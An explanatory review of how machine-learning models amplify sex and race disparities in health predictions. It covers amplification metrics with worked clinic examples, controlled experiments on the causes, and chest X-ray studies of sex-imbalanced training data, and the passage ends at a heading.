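# How skewed training data and correlated sensitive attributes amplify social bias in health prediction models

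## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model's predictions to differ more between groups of people than the labels it was trained on. The groups usually differ in sex, race or age. These are sensitive attributes, meaning traits on which unequal treatment is a social or legal concern. In health care, the models estimate whether a patient has or will develop a condition. The idea began in image recognition, which still influences some aspects of the measures health researchers use.

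For example, suppose a clinic holds records on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and its doctors have labelled 40% of the women and 20% of the men as depressed. A model trained on such records flags 50% of the women and 12% of the men. The gap between the sexes grows from 20 percentage points in the labels to 38 in the predictions, and the ratio rises from 2.0 to about 4.2. The total number of people rises only from 600 labelled to 620 flagged, because the model flags 100 more women and 80 fewer men than the doctors labelled.

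A model that flagged 40% of the women and 20% of the men would have reproduced the difference without amplifying it. It could still be much less accurate for one sex than for the other, because a model can match the total for each sex while flagging the wrong people.

### From a patient's record to a flag

The clinic's model is a supervised classifier: it learns from examples whose answers are already known. Each patient contributes a set of features (age, sleep, past prescriptions, perhaps words from an interview) and a label, here depressed or not depressed. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its average error over all the examples as small as possible. This procedure includes no measure of fairness between groups.

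For a new patient, the model returns a risk score between 0 and 1, and the clinic flags everyone whose score is at or above a decision threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on the medical stakes, not a statistical optimum. In their example of a model for ovarian tumours, a threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour.

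Suppose the clinic's model flags 320 of the 400 women with a depression label and 90 of the 200 men with one. The 80 women and 110 men it misses are false negatives. The false-negative rate, the share of sick patients whom the model misses, is therefore 20% for women and 55% for men. The model also flags 180 women and 30 men without the label, who are false positives. Its overall accuracy is 80%.

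### Three kinds of skew, and faulty labels

Class imbalance means that one label is much rarer than the other. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest consequence, which is that a classifier built only for accuracy learns to predict the common label every time, because mistakes on the rare label barely lower its accuracy. If 2% of the clinic's patients were depressed, a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

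Under-representation depends on how many people are in a group, whatever their labels. The clinic has 1,000 patients of each sex, so neither is under-represented. If it had 1,000 women and 50 men, men would be heavily under-represented, even if exactly 30% of each sex had the label.

The clinic does have a correlation between attribute and label, because women are twice as likely as men to have the diagnosis. This correlation is the skew that a model amplifies. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses chest X-ray examples to show that such a skew can have different origins. More men than women in a dataset may really have the disease, because of physiology or past disparities in care, or the people who assigned the labels may have applied different policies to the two sexes.

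Different labelling policies lead to a fourth problem, label bias, in which the recorded label departs from the true condition more often, or in a different direction, for one group. Counting the patients in each group doesn't reveal it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied these problems separately by introducing them into seven datasets, two of them medical. They deleted members of the disadvantaged group from the training data to create under-representation, and switched some of that group's positive labels to negative to create label bias. They left the test data unchanged so that they could measure the effects. They concluded that under-representation does less harm than researchers usually suppose, and that label bias was far more serious when the features also revealed group membership.

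That last condition is called subgroup separability, which is how easily group membership can be inferred from the model's input. Sex can often be inferred from other features, alone or together, so deleting the column marked "sex" does not stop a model from using it.

### The first metric and its repair

In a 2017 paper, Zhao and colleagues first measured bias amplification in models that label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. In the training images of cooking, the cook was a man 33% of the time. When the trained model labelled new images, it identified the cook as a man only 16% of the time. Their way of measuring amplification became standard.

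Zhao and colleagues defined a bias score as one group's share of all the cases with a given label, and amplification as the rise in that share from the training labels to the predictions. In the clinic, women make up 400 of the 600 patients with a depression label, or 0.67, and 500 of the 620 whom the model flags, or 0.81, so amplification is 0.14. In the photographs, amplification averaged 0.050 across all 212 activities and 0.072 across those in which one sex held more than 70% of the roles in the training labels.

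Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, kept the idea and rebuilt the arithmetic. They write A for the attribute and T for the task, the thing to be predicted, and they measure the influence of A on predictions of T as

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T}=\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\Big[y_{at}\,\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\Big]$$

$$\Delta_{at}=P(\hat T_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

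Δ is the rate at which the model assigns the label to a group, minus the label's rate in that group in the data. The switch y equals 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. A positive Δ therefore counts as amplification when y is 1, and a negative Δ does when y is 0.

In the clinic, 30% of all patients carry the label. The rate is higher among women, so their y is 1 and their Δ is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The rate is lower among men, so their y is 0, and their Δ of 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08 counts as +0.08 in the sum. Dividing the total of 0.18 by two groups and one task gives 0.09. With two groups and one label, the metric is half the increase in the gap between the groups' rates.

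The directional metric corrects a serious fault in the 2017 metric, which treats a label as "male" if men have more than half of the cases. That may only mean that the data contain more men. Suppose the clinic had 3,000 men instead of 1,000, with all the percentages unchanged. Men would then have 600 of the 1,000 depression labels but only 360 of the 860 flags, and the 2017 metric would give an amplification of −0.18, although the model treats every patient exactly as before. The directional metric would still give 0.09. Wang and Russakovsky found this problem in COCO, a collection of photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women. The 2017 metric counted ovens as male-linked there, although women appeared with them more often than chance would predict.

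The older metric also leaves out groups that are negatively correlated with the label. In one of their worked examples, a model assigns the label to no one in one group and to everyone in another, but the score is still zero because the metric counts only a third group, for whom the model made no errors.

The 2017 metric's remaining fault is that it could not separate two kinds of error in image models, which predicted both a person's sex and the object in the picture. For keyboards, the apparent bias toward men came from the model guessing "man" too often when it was shown a keyboard, not from over-predicting keyboards near men. This fault matters less in a clinic because a depression model has no reason to predict sex, so only amplification from the attribute (sex) to the label (depression) applies.

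Neither metric is very stable. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted one threshold in the original image model so that it predicted "man" as often as men appeared, amplification on the 2017 metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They also found that retraining a model from a different random starting point could noticeably change its amplification while barely changing its accuracy. A figure such as 0.09 is therefore weak evidence if it comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval.

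### Balanced data

Suppose the doctors had labelled 30% of each sex, and the model flagged 40% of the women and 20% of the men. The model would have created a 20-point gap that was not in the labels. The directional metric would still be zero, because neither sex is linked to the label in the data, so the 10-point rise for women and the 10-point fall for men have opposite signs in the sum and cancel.

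Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give a plausible example of this: a photo collection in which half the cooks are women, but it is mostly the women who wear hairnets, which nobody has labelled. A model can still learn that association. They also tested this case on COMPAS, a set of records on US defendants, from which they drew equal numbers of Black and white people who had and had not reoffended. A simple model using only age and criminal history predicted reoffending for 800 of the 1,748 Black defendants and 603 of the 1,748 white ones, but the directional metric gave 0.000.

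Their alternative, Directional Predictability Amplification, replaces counting with guessing. A small helper model tries to guess each person's true label from the sensitive attribute alone, and a second one tries to guess the main model's prediction from the same attribute. If Ψ stands for how well each helper does, then

$$\text{DPA}_{A\to T}=\frac{\Psi_{\text{model}}-\Psi_{\text{data}}}{\Psi_{\text{model}}+\Psi_{\text{data}}}$$

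The result lies between −1 and 1, and was 0.100 for the balanced defendants. A model's mistakes would distort the comparison, so Tokas and colleagues first flip true labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the predictions.

For the original clinic, that means flipping a fifth of the labels. A helper given only a patient's sex then predicts the label correctly 62% of the time and the model's flag 69% of the time, which gives a DPA of 0.05. Without the flipping, the first figure would be 70% and the DPA would be very slightly negative. Much of the helpers' accuracy has little to do with sex and arises because most patients are not depressed. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of hiring, where rejections always outnumber offers. They recommend the 2021 metric for such imbalanced data, and most clinical data are imbalanced in the same way.

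Leakage, an older predictability measure, works in reverse by predicting the attribute from the label, and it cannot distinguish between the two directions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), for example, still uses it.

### What a score of zero can hide

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners, defines amplification as the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the data, and then splits the difference into false positives and false negatives. For the clinic, this gives (180 − 80) − (30 − 110) = 180 per thousand, the 18 points by which the gap grew. Because every term is an error rate, a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, however far apart the groups are.

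"Accurate" here means matching the labels, which is the measure's greatest weakness. Suppose 300 of the clinic's men are depressed but the doctors have recognised only 200. A model that copies the labels exactly scores zero, yet leaves 100 depressed men without help. A better model that found all 300 men and flagged the same 400 women would get a negative score, as though it had understated a real difference between men and women.

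Wang and Russakovsky advise against reading low bias amplification as a sign of fairness when the labels are themselves biased. Their example is the COMPAS risk scores, whose underlying labels come from arrest records. The scores show almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, yet their false-positive rates differ widely by race at every realistic threshold. A diagnosis of depression is probably better evidence of depression than an arrest is of a crime, but it is much less reliable than the label "oven" on a picture of an oven.

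Faulty labels distort other measures as well. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tested a model that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference outline. The average scores of the best- and worst-served age groups differed by 0.040 when experts had drawn the reference outlines. The difference rose to 0.056 for the same model when the reference outlines were machine-made, which were poorer for younger women. They call this a "biased ruler". They also use "amplification" to mean a widening of such accuracy gaps, which differs from the definition used here.

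### Other measures of fairness

The clinic example shows how amplification relates to the more common measures. All four models below make predictions for the same 400 women and 200 men with a depression label.

| Model | Women flagged (correctly) | Men flagged (correctly) | Directional amplification | False-negative rate, women / men | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 (320) | 120 (90) | 0.09 | 20% / 55% | 0.24 |
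| Equal miss rates | 500 (240) | 120 (120) | 0.09 | 40% / 40% | 0.24 |
| Matching totals | 400 (360) | 200 (100) | 0 | 10% / 50% | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 400 (400) | 200 (200) | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0.50 |

A gap in false-negative rates shows which group's illness is missed more often, which is often what matters to a patient. Fairness researchers call equal false-negative rates "equal opportunity", a standard that *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* applies to predictions of falls. The standard does not account for false alarms. The model with equal miss rates meets it exactly, yet wrongly flags 260 women and no men and amplifies bias as much as the original model. The model with matching totals shows no amplification but misses half of the depressed men.

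The AUC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no patient's risk would then reach a sensible threshold. If the clinic divided only the men's scores by 100, the model would flag no men, but the AUC for each sex would stay the same.

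Checking calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal that trick. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends comparing AUCs between groups only alongside a measure of calibration. But equal AUCs and good calibration do not rule out amplification. Suppose 40% of women and 20% of men have the outcome, and a model gives every woman a risk of 40% and every man a risk of 20%. The model is perfectly calibrated for both sexes and has an AUC of 0.5 for each, yet at a threshold of 30% it flags all of the women and none of the men.

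A gap in accuracy may also have a cause outside the model. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, notes that when a disease looks different in two groups, it may not be possible to predict it equally well in both.

The disparate impact ratio divides the rate at which the model flags one group by the rate for the other, usually the smaller by the larger. It needs no labels, which helps when the labels are suspect. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, though Matos and colleagues caution that this "four-fifths rule" is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture the US law on disparate impact. The original model scores 0.24, but even the perfect model scores only 0.50, because the ratio compares the model with equal rates and the labels themselves are unequal. Amplification instead compares the model's gap with the 20-point gap in the labels. The choice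 between the two measures depends on why the doctors diagnosed twice as many women, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that the same dataset will fit opposing causal explanations equally well.

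## Controlled experiments on why classifiers exaggerate correlations

When a model flags 50% of women but doctors labelled only 40%, the excess can have several causes, and researchers can rarely tell from clinical records which one is responsible. They have therefore studied the causes using formulas, simulated data and altered photographs, which let them set the prevalence in each group and change one condition at a time. Most of the causes they found are failures of learning, but one affects even a model that makes the best possible use of its data.

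### Turning risks into yes-or-no answers

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated how far the best possible classifier over-predicts the more common label. They assumed that each feature follows one bell curve among sick patients and another, equally wide, among healthy ones, and that the features are independent of each other once the label is known. The over-prediction then depends on the prevalence, p, and the distance, D, between the average sick and healthy patients, measured in standard deviations. A small D means the features are weak.

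The calculation starts from the odds that a patient is sick, which combine the prevalence with the evidence from that patient's features. On a logarithmic scale the two add up:

$$\text{log-odds of being sick}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+E$$

The evidence E has a standard deviation of D, and it averages +D²/2 among the sick and −D²/2 among the healthy. With a decision threshold of 50%, the classifier flags everyone whose log-odds are above zero. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D. The classifier then leaves unflagged a share Φ(β − D/2) of the sick and a share Φ(β + D/2) of the healthy. Everyone else gets a flag. The excess of flags over cases, which is Proposition 1 of the paper, is therefore

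$$B=1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p$$

If exactly half the population is sick, β and the excess are both zero. The classifier flags too many people if more than half are sick, and too few if fewer than half are.

The proposition describes a single population, but it applies to each of two groups separately if the model can tell them apart. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are sick.

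| | Flagged in the 60% group | Flagged in the 40% group | Gap (points) | Sick patients missed (60% group / 40% group) | Accuracy in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features (D = 0.5) | 80% | 20% | 60 | 14% / 71% | 63% |
| Strong features (D = 2) | 62% | 38% | 23 | 11% / 21% | 85% |

With weak features, the gap between the groups triples, from 20 points in actual disease rates to 60 points in the rates at which the classifier flags patients. In the 60% group, every patient starts with log-odds of 0.41, and the average healthy patient's features lower that by only 0.125. This patient still has a 57% risk, so the classifier flags them. With strong features, the same patient's risk would be 17%. In the 40% group, weak features leave the average sick patient with a risk of 43%, so the classifier doesn't flag them.

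The risk scores are calibrated, so the average score in each group must equal the share of its members who are sick, which is 60% in one group and 40% in the other. The scores therefore don't exaggerate the difference between the groups. Amplification appears only when the threshold converts scores into yes-or-no predictions, so that a risk of 57% becomes a yes and a risk of 43% becomes a no.

Leino and colleagues call this amplification unavoidable because any other rule would make more mistakes. But they count a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few clinics would accept. With a threshold of 30%, a model using the weak features would flag 99% of one group and 79% of the other. The gap would return to about 20 points, but the model would flag nearly everyone. The gain in accuracy is also small. The best classifier with weak features is right 63% of the time, compared with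 60% for a rule that flags everyone in one group and no one in the other.

The effect also depends on the model having access to group membership. Suppose it has no such access, and that sick patients' features have the same distribution in both groups, as do healthy patients'. The best classifier then treats everyone as coming from a population in which half are sick. With weak features, it flags 60% of the sick and 40% of the healthy in each group, or 52% of one group and 48% of the other. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, while accuracy falls only from 63% to 60%.

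The formula still works fairly well on real features, which fit its assumptions less closely. In a diabetes dataset where 66% of people had the more common label and D was 1.15, a simple classifier predicted that label about 8 percentage points too often, close to the formula's 9. In a breast cancer dataset with a similar split (63% had the more common label) but stronger features (D = 1.81), the excess was only about 2 points.

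### Many weak clues

Proposition 1 predicts no excess when the two labels are equally common, but Leino and colleagues still found one. They traced it to stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure that adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a few examples.

In one experiment, researchers simulated data with one strong feature pointing to each label, then added many weak features that all pointed slightly toward the same label. The best possible classifier would give each weak feature a tiny weight. Models trained on 100 to 1,000 examples gave these features too much weight, and the small excesses added up. With 1,000 weak features, the model predicted the favoured label about 74% of the time instead of 50%. More training data reduced the problem because the weights had time to approach their correct values. A support vector machine, another type of linear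 classifier, showed the same bias when trained with stochastic gradient descent but little of it when trained with a different algorithm, sequential minimal optimisation.

The most striking real example is a prostate dataset with labels split 51% to 49%. The model gave nearly every patient the same label and was right 53% of the time. When the researchers kept only the most influential features, its overprediction of that label fell from 47 percentage points to 10, and accuracy rose to 90%.

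That is good evidence that the weak features caused the bias, but it doesn't fully support the explanation. Only 44% of the features in the prostate data pointed toward the label the model over-predicted, so a simple count of features would have predicted the opposite bias.

These tests examine the total for one label, not a difference between groups. The same fault could widen a gap between the sexes if sex were correlated with the diagnosis and many features were each weakly correlated with sex, as pitch and word choice might be in a recorded interview.

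### Exceptions that a model memorises

Some combinations of group and label are so rare that a model can memorise their examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this problem in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. They trained models of different sizes to recognise blond hair, and gave each of the four combinations of sex and hair colour the same total weight so that training would penalise errors on blond men heavily.

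The smallest model had an error rate of 25.6% on the combination it classified least accurately. The largest models made no errors on the training photographs, but they misclassified more than 60% of blond men in new photographs. Their average error was still lower than the smallest model's.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how many examples a large model has to memorise under each solution. They simulated 3,000 examples in which a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and the true signal was much noisier. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise only the 10% of examples that are exceptions. A model that follows the true signal has to memorise more, because the true signal is too noisy to give the right label in many examples. They proved that training a linear model leads to the solution that needs less memorising, provided that the exceptions are rare enough and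 the shortcut is clear enough. Consistent with this explanation, larger models in the simulations no longer did worse on any group when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise or made exceptions as common as typical examples.

A model that has memorised the blond men in its training data still applies the shortcut to new blond men and classifies them as not blond, so the predicted rate of blond hair among men falls below the true rate. Sagawa and colleagues measured errors rather than amplification, but errors in this direction widen the predicted gap between the sexes. *BRIDGE the Gap* predicts the same pattern when a model is trained in the ordinary way on data that under-represents English learners. The model would wrongly withhold high scores from English learners and wrongly give them to other pupils.

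*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) later tested how models learn a shortcut with and without memorisation. In its simulated data, the shortcut was again right 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the true signal. The model always learned the shortcut first. When the examples had no individual details to memorise, the model kept making errors where the shortcut was wrong, and correcting those errors moved it to the true signal. When the examples had such details, the model memorised these exceptions and its training error fell to zero. This left no error to correct, so it never learned the true signal. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons does much of this memorising. Those neurons strongly affected training accuracy on the rare examples but barely affected it on the common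 ones.

The finding that larger models do worse does not always hold. Sagawa and colleagues themselves found that when training gave no extra weight to rare combinations, models of every size did badly on them. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, larger models did no worse on the worst-served group, and often did better if pretrained on other data.

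*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally helped that group, but only with a suitable method for balancing the labels. Two common methods, showing the model examples with the rarer label more often and giving those examples more weight, failed badly in long training runs on CelebA. The researchers believe the model overfitted to the few images of blond men, which were repeated many times during training.

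### Too few sick patients

Most health datasets contain far fewer sick people than healthy ones, which makes coincidences among the sick look meaningful. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, illustrate this with a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the disease and present in half of all patients. The chance that it takes the same value in all n sick patients is 2^(1−n). With ten sick patients that is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 irrelevant features, about two will be identical in every sick patient. Comparison with healthy patients can expose the coincidence, because about half of them will share the value.

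Adding healthy patients can therefore help, even though it worsens the class imbalance. Hackstein and Bender tested the idea on tissue images from Camelyon17, a cancer dataset in which the hospital that supplied an image can act as a shortcut. They arranged the data so that the hospital marker appeared in 90% of the tumour images and 10% of the others. They kept the number of tumour images at 100 and added more and more tumour-free images. The model's accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of hospital and label, was lowest when the two labels were equally common. It rose as they added images, then fell when there were 30 tumour-free images for every tumour image.

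In *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model on simulated data with two features. One reliably distinguished the two labels, while the other was informative about only one label and misleading in some later tests. When they cut the share of positive cases in the training data from 50% to 10%, the weight on the unreliable feature rose from 0.51 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means the model uses only that feature.

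However, the second model recognised only 0.1% of the positive cases, even in its own training data. Because it flagged almost no one, its weights are weak evidence of how a working model would behave.

They also trained models on 100 photographs of retinas and reduced the share with eye disease from 50% to 25%. The macro-averaged F1 score, which weights both labels equally, fell from 0.62 to 0.57. But because the total stayed at 100, the number of diseased eyes also halved, so either the lower share or the smaller number could explain the fall.

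Hackstein and Bender's results suggest that the number of tumour images matters more than the ratio of tumour-free to tumour images, at least for tumour images without the hospital shortcut. Under ordinary training with ten tumour-free images for each tumour image, doubling the number of tumour images from 100 to 200 raised the F1 score from 86.9% to 92.0%. Tripling the ratio while keeping 100 tumour images lowered the score only from 86.9% to 85.3%.

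Neither study used a sensitive attribute as the shortcut, so they are only indirectly relevant to amplification between groups. Severe imbalance can even hide the problem. When Zuo and colleagues used ordinary training on interviews with 31 depressed and 76 non-depressed people, the resulting model labelled everyone as not depressed. It therefore predicted the same rate of depression for women and men. If depression was more common among the women, the model's amplification would be negative, even though the model would be useless to everyone.

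### Groups made from inverted photographs

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric. To create groups with no real connection to the label, they inverted some images, as in a photographic negative, and left the rest unchanged. The images came from Fashion MNIST, which contains clothing pictures, and CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs. The researchers randomly divided the categories in each collection into positive and negative classes, and repeated this 20 times.

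The researchers varied the strength of the correlation between inversion and the label with a parameter, ε. They inverted each positive image with probability 1/2 − ε and each negative image with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0, inversion was unrelated to the label. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of positive images and 80% of negative ones. At ε = 0.5, inversion alone was enough to determine the label.

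Amplification was zero at ε = 0 and generally grew with the correlation, until the correlation was nearly complete and there was little room left to exaggerate it. The result at ε = 0 is not very informative, because the directional metric cannot detect a gap that a model creates from balanced data. When the correlation was complete, amplification on the photographs was negative. The researchers suspect this was because the model sometimes failed to detect that a photograph was inverted.

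They then varied the model and the training:

- **Capacity:** Amplification was highest in the smallest and largest models and lowest in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can detect both inversion and the object and uses inversion to become more confident. The amount of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, that minimised amplification was almost three times the amount that maximised accuracy.
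- **Training data:** Accuracy always improved with more data. Amplification first rose and then fell, probably because models with very little data learned coincidences and missed the real correlation.
- **Overconfidence:** Among larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together. Among smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose, so overconfidence alone is a poor warning sign.
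- **Training time:** Amplification was strongest early in training, then declined, and increased slightly at the end.

The result for small models differs from that of Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest model did best on blond men, because the models were trained differently. Sagawa and colleagues' training heavily penalized the model for ignoring rare combinations. Hall and colleagues used ordinary training, which penalizes a small model only slightly for using the shortcut.

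Early in training, the models were very accurate on images that fitted the correlation and very inaccurate on the exceptions, which suggested that they had learned to recognise inversion before they could recognise the objects. To test this, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the models predicted whether an image was inverted and the object in it determined the group. Early in training, these models showed a smaller gap between groups than the data did, but most of that reduction disappeared later.

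In a second test, the researchers blended two photographs into one, with one determining the label and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. When the group photograph was faint, the model reduced the gap. Amplification began to increase once the group photograph was the more visible one, and became positive as the group became still easier to see.

Amplification thus occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. The two-group calculation agrees with this: the gap tripled when group membership was available to the model and evidence about the disease was weak, and it shrank when group membership was unavailable. Some medical data may meet both conditions, such as a scan that shows a patient's sex more clearly than an early disease. Hall and colleagues tested only images, with two groups and two labels. They note that checking how recognisable a group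 is may require building a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, which developers may not want to do.

### One model for both groups, or one for each

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, give the term a different meaning. They compare a joint model, trained on both groups together, with two separate models, each trained on one group. If R₁ and R₂ are a model's average errors on the two groups, their measure is

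$$\text{ADD}=\frac{|R_2(\text{joint})-R_1(\text{joint})|}{|R_2(\text{separate})-R_1(\text{separate})|}$$

The denominator measures how much harder one group is to predict when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 means that joint training has widened this gap, which they call amplification. This definition concerns errors, not how often the model flags each group. For example, in the two-group calculation with weak features, the model is wrong about 37% of patients in both groups, so the gap in errors is zero even though the gap in flags has tripled.

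The theory covers ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a number and penalises large weights. Subramonian and colleagues combine the features at random into a chosen number of new ones to imitate neural networks of different sizes. They then derive formulas for each group's error when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all very large.

These formulas show that amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and no shortcut exists, as long as the groups differ in other ways, such as how much their features vary or how the features relate to the outcome. A joint model has to use one set of weights for both groups, and those weights may fit one group better than the other.

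Model size also matters. With more features than examples, the ratio peaks when the model has about as many parameters as examples, and stays above 1 for larger models. When the numbers of features and examples are similar, large models can greatly amplify the gap.

The ratio can also fall below 1, which means that joint training narrows the gap. One reason lies in the separate models used for comparison. Models are often least reliable when they have about as many parameters as training examples. If the groups are equal in size, each separate model trains on half the data, so it reaches this point with half as many parameters as the joint model. The gap between the separate models is then unusually large, which makes the joint model's gap look small.

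A second reason is that one group can benefit from the other's better labels. Subramonian and colleagues tested this by training models to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. They coloured the digit images red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits learned poorly from its noisy labels, but one trained on both colours also learned the shapes from the red digits and did about equally well on both.

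This might also happen in a clinic whose records contain more random errors for men than for women. The joint model is less likely to help if doctors systematically overlook depression in men, because it could learn that pattern from the labels as easily as it learns the signs of illness.

The effect of training time on amplification depends on how amplification is defined. In the theory, a large model starts with a ratio near 1, and amplification grows as training continues. Hall and colleagues found the strongest amplification at the beginning of training. Their groups were also unusually easy to recognise, so the two results do not conflict. Neither result supports a general rule about when to stop training.

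The theory closely matched the researchers' simulations and correctly predicted the narrowing on coloured digits, where they used a real neural network. But it assumes roughly bell-shaped features with no missing values, whereas medical records have many gaps. Its simplified networks are linear, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear ones may amplify bias by other mechanisms. The theory's models also predict a number without applying a decision threshold, so the amplification described by Proposition 1 cannot occur in them.

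## Medical images from training sets in which one sex is scarce

Researchers can control the balance of the sexes in a set of real medical images by choosing which patients to include. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in training sets of chest X-rays. Later studies of underrepresented groups in medical imaging often build on their result, but several have found performance gaps between the sexes that remain even when the training set has equal numbers of women and men.

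### Fewer women, but the same rate of disease

The experiment used two public collections. NIH Chest-XRay14 contains 112,120 images labeled for 14 diseases, and 56.5% of the images are of men. CheXpert contains 224,316 images and is about 60% male. Software extracted the labels in both collections from written medical reports.

Larrazabal and colleagues built training sets of equal size that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. They made each disease equally common among the images of men and of women. They tried three types of neural network, repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, and calculated the AUC separately for male and female test patients.

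Because the disease rates were equal for both sexes, a model could not improve its predictions by using sex as a shortcut. If a mostly male training set led to worse results for women, the cause had to be under-representation. The experiment provides little evidence about amplification, because the labels contained no difference between the sexes for a model to exaggerate and the AUC doesn't depend on how many people a model flags.

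Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. This happened in both collections and with all three networks. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex across all the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

Balancing the training set did not significantly reduce performance for the sex that had been overrepresented. For example, men's AUC was not significantly different with a balanced set, even though it had half as many images of men as an all-male one. Larrazabal and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity itself helps a model generalise. Diminishing returns would also explain it, since a model may gain little from the second half of a very large set of male images. The result also does not rule out a small drop in AUC, because they counted a difference as significant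 only if its p-value was 0.01 or less.

### Breast tissue, faulty labels and chest drains

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that a model trained only on women can still do worse on women than on men. The scarcity of one sex in the training data therefore does not fully explain the gap in performance. One example was pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. In the NIH data, their models detected it better in men whatever the share of women in training.

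Other researchers had suspected breast tissue as the cause, since it can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. The idea is plausible because, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes, breast shadows also make chest X-rays harder for radiologists to read.

Weng and colleagues tested it with tighter controls on the data. Some patients in the NIH collection had a single X-ray and one had 184, so a few patients could dominate training. They kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible, and trained a separate model for each disease on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, they let disease rates differ between the sexes as in the original data, so their experiment isolates the effect of under-representation less cleanly.

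The researchers then cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. Comparing the two collections gives even stronger evidence against the breast-tissue explanation. For pneumothorax, the models performed better on men in the NIH data and on women in CheXpert, although breast tissue would shade women's lungs in both.

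Weng and colleagues also tested each collection's pneumothorax model on the other collection. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, regardless of where the model had been trained. This suggests a problem in the NIH test data, possibly faulty labels. Text-mining software can classify a report of "no change from previous" as healthy, even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Choosing images with a disease label improved measured performance in both collections, but more so in NIH, which is consistent with many of its "healthy" labels being wrong. However, the researchers did not establish that labelling errors were more common for women, and concluded only that unknown features of the datasets were the main cause.

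Chest drains could be one of those features. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a visible drain means someone has already made the diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for both collections were more likely to classify an image as negative if it showed no drain. They did worst on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. This shortcut would produce a gap between the sexes if such patients were more common in one sex, and the gap could reverse from one hospital to another.

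Unequal numbers of men and women in the training data may still contribute to the performance gap between them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in all three collections that recorded sex, with smaller gaps in the two that had a more even split. But the three collections also differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the split.

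### COVID-19 and a hidden change of design

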